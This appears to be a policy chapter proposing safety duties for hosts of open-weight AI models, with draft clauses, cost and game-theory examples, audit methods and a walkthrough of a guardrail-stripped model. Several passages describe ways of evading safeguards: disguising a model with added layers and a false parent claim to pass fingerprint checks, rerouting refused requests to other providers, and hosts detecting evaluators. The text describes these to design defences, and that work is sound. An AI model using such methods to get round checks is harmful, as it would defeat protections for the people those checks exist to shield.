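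Anthropic was the only leading developer that declined to sign. It also has a commercial interest, because it sells closed models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a company statement that Anthropic had never called for a ban, and he described open-weight models without dangerous capabilities as "a public good". He also argued that barring American businesses from using Chinese models wouldn't prevent attacks, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) therefore presents both companies as opponents of such bans.

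Amodei wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, tighter controls on chips, and action against companies that copy closed models through distillation. None of these measures would impose a duty on hosts. He wrote that it is very difficult to add guardrails to open-weight models or monitor their use. That is true for the company that releases a model, but much less so for an inference provider. So neither Nvidia nor Anthropic has taken a position on the kind of agreement discussed here.

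### Neutral infrastructure

Supporters of neutrality compare a model with ordinary software. A university that offers copies of Linux isn't responsible for a crime someone commits with one. Dries Buytaert's Drupal example in *Responsibility follows control* makes the same point. Hugging Face (2024) told a US government agency that most risks from open-weight models resemble those of other software and depend on how people use them. It concluded that policy "should target use cases".

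Prosecuting the person who misuses a model, rather than the hub that hosts it, also leaves lawful users alone. If a hub were liable for crimes it can't see, it would remove anything that looked risky, including models with mostly lawful users.

This is a good reason not to hold hosts liable for every harm that follows from a model, but a much weaker reason to excuse them from responsibility for decisions they control. In the same comments, Hugging Face compared models designed for harassment or non-consensual sexual images to malware, and said it moderates them. It also listed warnings, gating and removal among the tools a platform can use to limit a model's availability. Even Buytaert, who firmly supports open weights, accepts that distributors have some duties.

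Truth on the Market opposes bans on open models but goes further, suggesting that the firms providing access to models may be able to prevent misuse at the lowest cost. Its main example is a closed developer detecting attempts to copy its model, so this isn't a specific endorsement of duties on companies that host other developers' weights. The same reasoning applies to those companies, though, because they can also see accounts, payments and patterns of requests.

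The neutrality argument is weakest for Spaces, the demos that often run on Hugging Face's own servers. In a July letter published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), Senator Margaret Hassan asked the company about AI Forensics' findings on tools that undress people in images. Hugging Face had reportedly said that it was technically unable to filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform. It had also acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers of image-editing tools had adopted. Hassan asked whether it had tried filtering or scanning, and which duties belonged to the hub, the Space's operator and the model's developer.

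Hugging Face may well be right that one filter can't cover every Space, since different Spaces run different code. But it could require a filter in the kind of Space that causes the most trouble. An agreement could do this while protecting hosts from responsibility for things they can't see:

> A host that carries out its duties does not break this agreement when a user misuses a model. It need not monitor what people do with downloaded files. A hub that runs a public tool for editing pictures of people must supply a safety classifier. The tool's operator may replace the classifier only with one that performs at least as well.

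The first sentence protects a host only from penalties under the agreement. A victim could still sue, and only a legislature could change that.

American law also gives drafters a reason to focus on services. According to Truth on the Market, a ban on a free model file under emergency economic powers would probably run into an exemption for informational materials. Courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. The agreement's duties for inference providers would therefore probably be easier to defend in court, if a government later made them law, than any attempt to stop people from sharing weights.

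### Research and due process

Researchers worry that a company will remove their work based on a judgement nobody can check. Hugging Face conceded in 2024 that there were no "standards or clear methods for definitive access decisions". It said its own decisions had depended on test results, documentation and the social context in which people would use the model. These factors are sensible, but two moderators could consider them all and reach opposite conclusions.

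StarPII, a model that finds personal data, is a difficult case. Its developers used it to remove private information from training data, but someone could also use it to search leaked documents for names and addresses. Hugging Face thinks models for such sensitive work need different rules and a narrower group of users, but someone would still have to decide who those users are.

The agreement could make mistakes worse because hubs would share the digital identifiers of models they take down. If one hub wrongly removed a hate-speech model that researchers used to build a detector, the others might remove it automatically. Its developer would then lose every major outlet at once, and winning an appeal at the first hub wouldn't restore the model on the others.

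Hubs already make these decisions without an agreement, as Hugging Face did with GPT-4chan, and the earlier clauses would add reasons, deadlines and appeals. However, those appeals go to another employee of the same company. A further clause could give researchers an independent decision:

> A hub may not remove a model only because another signatory has removed it, unless the model is for making sexual content of a minor, or of a real person without consent. If the uploader gives a credible research purpose for any other model, the hub must consider gating it before removing it. An uploader who loses an appeal may ask an independent panel, including academics and open-source developers, to decide within 30 days. The hub must follow the panel's decision unless the law forbids it, and must tell the other signatories about any reversal within 24 hours.

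The panel would need outside experts for some cases, since few open-source developers can judge a model that designs viruses. The panel would also add a month to a dispute that might already have taken weeks. Gating would make that delay less disruptive by letting named colleagues continue to use the model.

This won't satisfy people who believe that only a court should restrict lawful research. Satisfying them would require dropping every duty to remove or gate lawful models, and the agreement could then do little about language models with their guardrails removed. The sponsors should therefore accept this disagreement openly.

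### Costs for small hosts

Buytaert warns that rules "only the largest labs can satisfy" could protect those labs from competition without making anyone safer. The law firm Mishcon de Reya has a similar reservation about Anthropic's proposal for mandatory tests. The firm considers the proposal defensible in principle but notes that it comes from a company with plenty of capital.

The same problem affects hosts because many compliance costs don't depend on a company's size. Suppose a compliance officer and an annual test cost $200,000. An inference provider with $2 million in revenue would spend 10% of it on compliance. *Hugging Face's CEO on Open Source AI* (Delangue, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's annual recurring revenue had passed $100 million, so Hugging Face would spend less than 0.2%. The small provider would have to raise its prices, and some of its customers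 would move to a larger host.

Exempting small hosts would show misusers which hosts to use, so sharing the costs is a better answer. Suppose 20 signatories with combined annual hosting revenue of $1 billion need $2 million a year for evaluators, reviewers and tracing tools. If they split the bill equally, each pays $100,000, which is 5% of revenue for a small provider earning $2 million a year. If they pay in proportion to revenue, each pays 0.2%, and that provider pays $4,000.

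Signatories must share the cost of evaluators, reviewers and tracing tools in proportion to their revenue from hosting models, so a host with no such revenue pays nothing. The agreement may require a tool only if hosts can run a free version on their own servers.

The clause reduces small hosts' disadvantage but doesn't remove it, because they would still have to install the software, check customers' identities and answer reports. It would also make the largest companies pay most of the bill, and they may expect more control in return.

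### Power for a few gatekeepers

The letter's signatories argue that relying on closed models leaves critical technology "in the hands of a few providers". Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics, including Trump administration adviser David Sacks, fear regulatory capture, in which safety rules end up protecting the largest companies. Truth on the Market expects that a ban on open models would give a few American firms "a legally protected moat".

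An agreement with hosts could have a similar effect without banning anything. A few hubs would hold uploaders' identity records, compare model fingerprints and decide which models to gate. Anyone who bought a hub would acquire these powers. Hugging Face agreed to sell itself to Nvidia about six weeks after its chief executive, Clément Delangue, wrote with colleagues in July that AI needed competition rather than consolidation. Inference providers outside the agreement could also lose much of their market if app stores accepted only apps that used signatory providers.

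People outside the United States and China have an additional reason to worry. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a finding that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer the processors AI needs. The United States and China together have 49 cloud regions with such processors, almost as many as the 52 in the rest of the world. A Kenyan university that needs a very large model may have to rent it from a foreign company, and the agreement would require the university to prove its identity to that company.

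Some of this concentration exists already. Hugging Face controls the main route by which local users get models, and it can change its rules tomorrow without consulting anyone. An agreement could limit that power as well as add to it:

Any host that carries out the duties may join on the same terms. No signatory may decide a case about a competitor's model. Evaluators must publish their reasons for putting a model on the capability list, and anyone may challenge an entry. Customers and uploaders may prove their identity through an approved body in their own region instead of giving documents to the host. The agreement expires after three years unless both the signatories and an independent board vote to renew it.

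The role for regional bodies is adapted from an idea by Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District. He wants institutions such as the African Union or Mercosur, the South American trade bloc, to help verify that AI chips comply with agreed rules, so that rich countries don't do all the checking.

No clause can completely remove the danger that a government will order a hub to use its gating system against a political opponent's model, and an expiry date wouldn't delete the system. If the sponsors think this danger outweighs the misuse they want to prevent, they should drop identity checks on downloads first, because these checks create sensitive records and are easy to defeat. Takedowns of deepfake models don't require records of who downloaded what.

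### Moving to foreign hubs and file sharing

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* gives the popular version of this objection as "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI". Gomes's more careful version is that when governments restrict access without offering a supervised alternative, people turn to informal channels, depend more on foreign clouds, or move to providers outside Western rules. Activity then shifts to places where nobody can audit it.

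He gives two main pieces of evidence. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia processors between October 2024 and May 2025. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools.

Both cases concern outright bans, so they show that some people evade bans, but not how customers react to an identity check or a filter. The survey's 69% also includes organisations that only had suspicions, and one employee is enough for an organisation to be counted.

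Gomes is also less opposed to duties for hosts than the paper's title suggests. He expects that if restrictions come with monitored cloud access and subsidies, more activity will remain where people can audit it. A hosted model with a safety classifier is close to monitored cloud access. His proposed remedies include liability for platforms that host large deployments without technical proof of what is running.

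He would prefer to build the safeguards into the chips. A tamper-proof component could record large training runs and check in regularly with a licensing body, and this might eventually reach people who run models at home. But existing chips will remain in use for years, and most current systems for proving what a machine is running work on ordinary processors, which are far slower for AI than graphics chips. One of his rules would also tie the most capable models to approved machines and prevent unauthorised copying, which is hard to reconcile with letting anyone download the weights.

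Displacement doesn't have to be zero for duties on hosts to be worthwhile. If people who leave face no checks at all, the duties detect more misuse overall when:

*share of misusers who stay × new detection rate > old detection rate*

Suppose hosts currently detect 10% of misusers, and the new duties raise this to 50% among those who stay. If half of the misusers leave, hosts still detect 25% of the original group. More than 80% would have to leave before the duties made detection worse. If hosts already detected 40%, that threshold would fall to 20%. The displacement objection is therefore stronger against adding duties to hosts that already monitor well than to hosts that do almost nothing.

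The formula leaves out lawful users, including the defenders the letter's signatories have in mind. The signatories argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' own. Their best example is Hugging Face's blocked breach analysis, reported in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026). Nvidia then launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to develop open security tools. Platformer considers the alliance mostly a lobbying effort, but the original problem is real even if that is so.

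Amodei doubts that wide access always favours defenders. He worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while producing and distributing a defence would take years. Both sides could be right, since the breach concerned computer security and his example concerns biology. This difference supports keeping the defenders' exception to safety classifiers limited to computer security.

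Removing a model from a hub can also make lawful users less safe. Hugging Face noted that people who share models by torrent can't easily receive updates. Someone who finds a removed model on BitTorrent may never learn that it has a serious fault, because the warning disappeared with the hub's page.

Signatories must offer verified researchers, security teams and public services affordable access to hosted models on the capability list. When a hub removes a model, it must leave a public notice giving the reason and any known faults, unless the notice would help people find illegal material. Every year, the body that runs the agreement must estimate how many lawful users and misusers each duty has driven away, and change or end any duty that has mainly driven away lawful users.

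Those estimates will be rough because nobody can measure what happens on private machines, but surveys of former customers and traffic data from routers would show large shifts.

An agreement can't control copies shared over BitTorrent or bind a foreign hub that refuses to sign. It can still be useful against deepfake tools or ordinary cybercrime if many people don't bother to look elsewhere. But if a few people with a model could cause a catastrophe, the objection that restrictions only displace misuse succeeds, and the only reliable protection is to test the model before release and withhold the weights if it fails.

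## Getting hosts to sign and checking that they comply

Cloud companies and a large model hub have already signed one agreement that covers other developers' models. It deals only with child sexual abuse, but its wording and first progress reports are the best available guide to how hosts might treat a broader one.

### The Safety by Design principles

The non-profits Thorn, which develops technology to combat child sexual abuse, and All Tech Is Human, a network for people who work on responsible technology, organised the Safety by Design commitments. They brought AI companies together in a working group in July 2023. According to Thorn (2024), Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI committed to the principles in April 2024. Invoke, which makes image-generation software, joined in July 2024.

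That list includes all three hyperscalers but not Hugging Face, even though Hugging Face helped write Thorn and All Tech Is Human's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), the paper that sets out the principles. An agreement's sponsors therefore shouldn't assume that a host that helps draft it will sign.

The principles explicitly cover models that other companies built. A signatory must host them "in a way that minimizes the hosting of models" that generate child abuse material, and must have clear rules against such models. It must also remove models built for this purpose from its platforms and search results. These requirements go further than the hyperscalers' frontier frameworks, but nobody could test whether a company has "minimized" its hosting of such models.

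Thorn and All Tech Is Human's *Reducing the Risk of Synthetic Content*, a submission to the US standards agency NIST, is more specific. It recommends that hosts assess every model before offering it. If a model can produce abuse images, on request or by accident, the host should fix it first. If no fix is practical, the host can block downloads and let people use the model only on the host's own servers, where it can filter prompts. A host should never offer a model that someone has optimised to make this material. Allowing use without download would be a good addition to the hub duties drafted earlier, though it achieves little once the weights are available elsewhere.

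### What the signatories reported

*Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025) collects the companies' accounts of their first year. Civitai reported removing 258 models optimised to produce child abuse material and blocking 380 attempts to upload such models. It also reported taking down 282 models after discovering that they could produce such material, and restoring 15 after fixing them.

But Civitai still didn't test models before hosting them, a gap Thorn had pointed out in July 2024. It relied heavily on user reports and told Thorn it lacked the hardware to test every model. It was planning a trial in which a group of processors would run set prompts on models and check the results automatically.

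Thorn didn't verify any of these figures, and at least one looks wrong. In October 2024, Civitai reported blocking more than 400 uploads of these models, according to Thorn (2025). Six months later, it reported a total of 380 since joining. A running total can't fall, so Civitai either changed how it counted or made a mistake.

The largest hosts disclosed less. Portnoff (2025) notes that Thorn and All Tech Is Human recommended quarterly reports, but only Civitai, Invoke and Metaphysic agreed to them. For the annual report, Amazon and Microsoft supplied links to documents they had already published. Google's account of its hosting describes its policies, customer terms and staged releases, but no tests of other developers' models.

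Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025), an October summary of the first year, called hosting and search "untapped chokepoints" because hubs weren't consistently testing uploads. The pledge had got companies to write rules, remove models and publish some numbers, but after eighteen months testing was still not routine.

### Why child abuse material was easier to agree on

British law prohibits making or possessing child sexual abuse material, whether or not a real child appears in it. A host loses no legitimate business by refusing a model built to produce such material, because the model has no lawful customers. Companies also already had systems to build on, such as lists of known images and an American centre that receives reports.

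Rules on cyberattacks and biological weapons are harder to agree on because harmful requests can look just like legitimate ones. A moderator can recognise most abuse images at a glance but may need a specialist to judge an answer about viruses.

Even child abuse material was hard to write rules for and to test for. Civitai had trouble writing consistent rules for cartoon children. AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* explains that UK developers couldn't check directly whether a model would produce this material, because creating it was illegal in all contexts. Testing for cyberattacks is easier in this respect, since an evaluator can usually ask for attack code and run it on an isolated machine.

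The 2024 paper encourages readers to apply its principles to other harms, including terrorism and intimate images of adults, but it doesn't mention cyberattacks or biological weapons. Sponsors could therefore split the agreement in two. Every signatory would accept the duties on sexual images of children and non-consensual sexual images of adults, and hosts could sign a second part, covering dangerous capabilities, later. Some hosts would never sign the second part, but they might not sign at all if the agreement were a single text.

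### What a host gains and loses by signing

A good reputation is the most obvious benefit of signing, but it may not help a host much. Civitai signed the principles and reported every quarter, but its card processor still dropped it in May 2025 over adult content that the principles didn't cover.

Signing could also help a host in court, because a host sued for carelessness could point to an independent test it had passed. But signing also creates risks. A victim could use the same standard against a host that had ignored it, and the US Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken public promise as deception. A host that promises nothing avoids the second risk. Lawmakers could make signing more attractive by letting hosts use compliance as a defence against some claims.

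Customers that have to answer for the AI services they buy, such as banks and hospitals, may prefer hosts that have signed. The agreement should also offer signatories benefits such as a shared review team or evaluators' detailed test results. It should not reserve child-protection tools for signatories, because withholding them from other hosts would put children at risk. Thorn, for example, has a list of file identifiers for models known to produce child abuse images, which Invoke uses to block uploads. OpenAI released a detection tool in November 2026, according to its *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*.

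Hosts also have reasons not to sign: the duties cost money and drive away customers who dislike them. Civitai reported that building moderation tools took about a quarter of its development time and nearly 20% of its payroll. A rival that skipped this work could charge less.

### Two providers and a tempting exit

Suppose two inference providers, A and B, each make $10 million a year in profit. The duties would cost each signatory $1 million. If only one signs, customers worth $2 million in profit move to the other. If both sign, there are fewer scandals, so businesses become more willing to use hosted open-weight models and each provider gains $2 million.

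The table shows A's annual profit, in millions of dollars. B's position is the same in reverse.

| | Both sign | Only A signs | Only B signs | Neither signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outside pressure | 11 | 7 | 12 | 10 |
| Large buyer requires signing | 11 | 9 | 10 | 8 |
| Law with an expected penalty of $4 million | 11 | 7 | 8 | 6 |

In the first row, both providers would earn more if both signed than if neither did. But if B signs, A makes $12 million by staying out and $11 million by signing. If B stays out, A makes $10 million by staying out and only $7 million by signing. A therefore stays out whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so neither signs and each makes $10 million.

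Now suppose a government department that brings each provider $2 million in profit decides to buy only from signatories. Signing then earns A more whether or not B signs. If B signs, A earns $11 million by signing and $10 million by staying out. If B stays out, A earns $9 million by signing, because it takes over B's share of the department's business, and $8 million by staying out.

A smaller contract might not be enough. If the department's business were worth $1.25 million to each provider, A would sign only if it expected B to sign. The sponsors could solve that problem with a starting condition:

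> The duties begin when hosts that together serve 70% of hosted open-weight use have signed. If the signatories' share later stays below 70% for six months, any host may leave.

This clause protects a host from being the only one to sign. In the example, it could work even without the government contract if the duties began only when both providers had signed and ended when either left. A would then know that if it left, both would return to $10 million. But with dozens of hosts, a small one could stay out and let the others reach 70%. The clause puts more pressure on large hosts, because the agreement might never start without them.

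A law can bind small hosts too, but only if regulators enforce it. The $4 million penalty in the table could represent a $20 million fine with a 20% chance of being caught. With a $10 million fine and the same chance of being caught, the expected penalty would be $2 million. If B ignored the law, A would then make $8 million by ignoring it too and $7 million by complying.

All of this depends on how many customers leave, which is the least certain part of the earlier coverage estimate. If only $500,000 in profit moved, A would sign as long as B did, even without a government contract or a law. Sponsors would also learn how much outside pressure they need from the trial suggested for that estimate, which would involve a few hosts.

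### When a joint refusal becomes a boycott

Competition law restricts agreements between rivals about whom they will deal with. If Amazon, Microsoft and Google met and decided not to host DeepSeek's next model, DeepSeek could call it a boycott, particularly since all three sell models of their own. Claiming to protect the public may not be a sufficient defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the US Supreme Court rejected a ban on competitive bidding that engineers had defended on safety grounds.

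The risk is lower for child abuse material, because refusing to supply something illegal doesn't restrict lawful trade. It is highest when signatories refuse a lawful model that competes with their own.

An independent standard reduces the risk because an outside body decides what to measure and publishes the results, while each host decides for itself whether to refuse. Thorn has led work on such a standard at IEEE, the engineering association behind the Wi-Fi standard, and the working group voted in September 2025 to send a draft to ballot. Standards also "enable third-party audits" (Thorn, 2025) because they give auditors something definite to check.

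Competitors can still capture a standards body. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members to keep plastic conduit out of its electrical code. The Supreme Court held that they weren't immune from antitrust claims. The agreement therefore needs rules about who decides:

Independent evaluators set the tests and decide which models go on the capability list. No signatory may hold a majority of votes or directly fund an evaluation of a competitor's model. Each host decides alone whether to offer a lawful model. Signatories must not discuss which lawful models, developers or customers to refuse, or what to charge.

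It also helps that an earlier clause stops a hub from removing a lawful model only because another signatory did. Sponsors should still get legal advice before the first meeting, and could ask the US Justice Department for its view of the plan in advance. A buyer that chooses its own suppliers is fairly safe legally, but several large buyers that agree on the same condition could face similar questions.

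### Four ways to check a host

An evaluator can test a hub by creating a harmless file, adding its identifier to the signatories' list of prohibited models, and uploading it from an ordinary account. A hub that follows the rules will block the upload. To test the fingerprint check, the evaluator could upload a safe derivative of a powerful model and name the wrong parent model. It could also report a planted file privately and time the hub's response.

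A few test files aren't enough to check whether a hub complies. A hub that misses one prohibited file in ten has a 12% chance of blocking every file in a 20-file test, but only a 4% chance in a 30-file test.

The evaluator can't lawfully upload a working model for making child abuse images, so it should instead upload files of random numbers with suspicious names. Finding out whether existing models can make such images is harder. Thorn and All Tech Is Human suggest connecting the image generator directly to a classifier, which returns a score without producing a viewable image, though they still advise companies to consult lawyers. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* describes measures that let authorised bodies test models, including for intimate images made without consent. But *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (Portnoff, 2025) lists a lack of scalable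 methods and standard test sets among the remaining obstacles.

To check an inference provider, the evaluator would send it the secret set of harmful and harmless requests described earlier. The evaluator should use ordinary accounts, because a host that recognises it could turn on stricter filters during the test. If the host checks identities, the evaluator would need to recruit real companies to open the accounts. It should also send some requests through a router to see whether another provider answers a request that one refuses. A lawyer could hold a sealed list of the test accounts, which the host would consult before reporting anyone to the police.

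Published counts cover far more cases than tests can, but Civitai's shrinking total shows why someone has to check them. An auditor with access to the host's records can do this by looking for the test cases. If the evaluator made 30 test uploads and the records contain only 27 of them, the published counts are probably missing real cases too. The auditor should also examine a random sample of closed reports, since a host could record every case and still decide some of them badly.

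Every year, an independent evaluator must make at least 30 test uploads to each hub and send test requests to each inference provider, without warning. An auditor chosen by the agreement's independent board must compare the host's published counts with its records. A host that fails must fix the problem and pass a new test within 30 days. Otherwise, the board must publish the failure and suspend the host from the list of signatories.

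Suspension matters most if a large buyer requires signing, because the host then loses that business until it passes.

### One model from upload to laptop

Suppose a developer releases Alder, a trillion-parameter open-weight model on the capability list. An anonymous user removes its guardrails, adds layers to disguise it, and uploads it to a signatory hub, claiming it was derived from a small chat model.

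| Time | Event | Who must act, and by when | Where control ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday noon | The user uploads the model | The hub, before publication | The fingerprint check finds no match, and the hub publishes the model |
| Tuesday noon | A researcher reports it privately | The hub, within seven days | People can keep downloading it until the hub acts |
| Wednesday | A customer takes a copy to a signatory provider | The provider, before running it | The customer can take the file elsewhere |
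| Thursday | A provider that hasn't signed starts selling access | Its cloud company, if that company has signed | Nobody can act under the agreement if the provider owns its hardware |
| Friday noon | The hub confirms the report | The hub, at once | Existing copies still work |

The hub should have caught this model on Monday from its size alone, so it should check size as well as the fingerprint. A more careful uploader could pass both checks by naming a large model that isn't on the capability list.

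The hub then acts within its deadline, but slowly. If people download the model 150 times a day, 600 copies are in circulation by Friday noon. The seven-day limit gives staff time to test a model, but the model doesn't have to remain open to everyone while they do so. The agreement should add a temporary measure:

> If a report gives credible evidence that a model is derived from one on the capability list and has had its guardrails removed, the hub must suspend downloads within 24 hours while it decides.

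That would stop downloads by noon on Wednesday, after about 300 copies. It would also let someone use a convincing false report to block an honest uploader's model for up to a week, so the hub should penalise people who repeatedly file false reports.

On Friday, the hub asks the uploader to verify their identity. The uploader doesn't reply, so the hub removes the model, posts a notice explaining why, blocks identical copies and sends the file's identifier to other signatories. Another hub that finds a copy must make its own decision, and can keep the model behind a gate if that copy's uploader completes the identity check. The original uploader has 30 days to appeal and can open a new account in the meantime.

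The signatory provider does better. Its customer repeats the claim about the small chat model, but the file's size shows that this is a lie. The provider tests the model, finds that it is as capable as Alder, and applies the catalogue duties. These allow it to run the model for a customer whose identity it has verified, with a classifier it has tested on this version. If the customer asks for help with an attack, the classifier will probably block the request. If an answer gets through and contributes to a serious incident, the provider must report it within 72 hours of finding out.

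The provider that hasn't signed might rent its processors from a cloud company that has. Alder needs at least 500 GB of memory, so the cloud company must verify who is renting the machines and require the provider, by contract, to perform the same duties. If the provider refuses, the cloud company can end the contract. If the provider owns its processors, the body that runs the agreement can invite it to sign but can't ask a card network to stop processing its payments, because selling access to the model is lawful.

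Most people who downloaded the file can't run a model this large at home, but some can, and others could rent a machine from a company outside the agreement. Nobody will check their identity, filter their requests or know that they have the model. Invoke has the same problem with its image software. It counted 3,302 requests for child abuse material on its hosted service, but it can't count requests made on the open-source version, which sends back no usage data.
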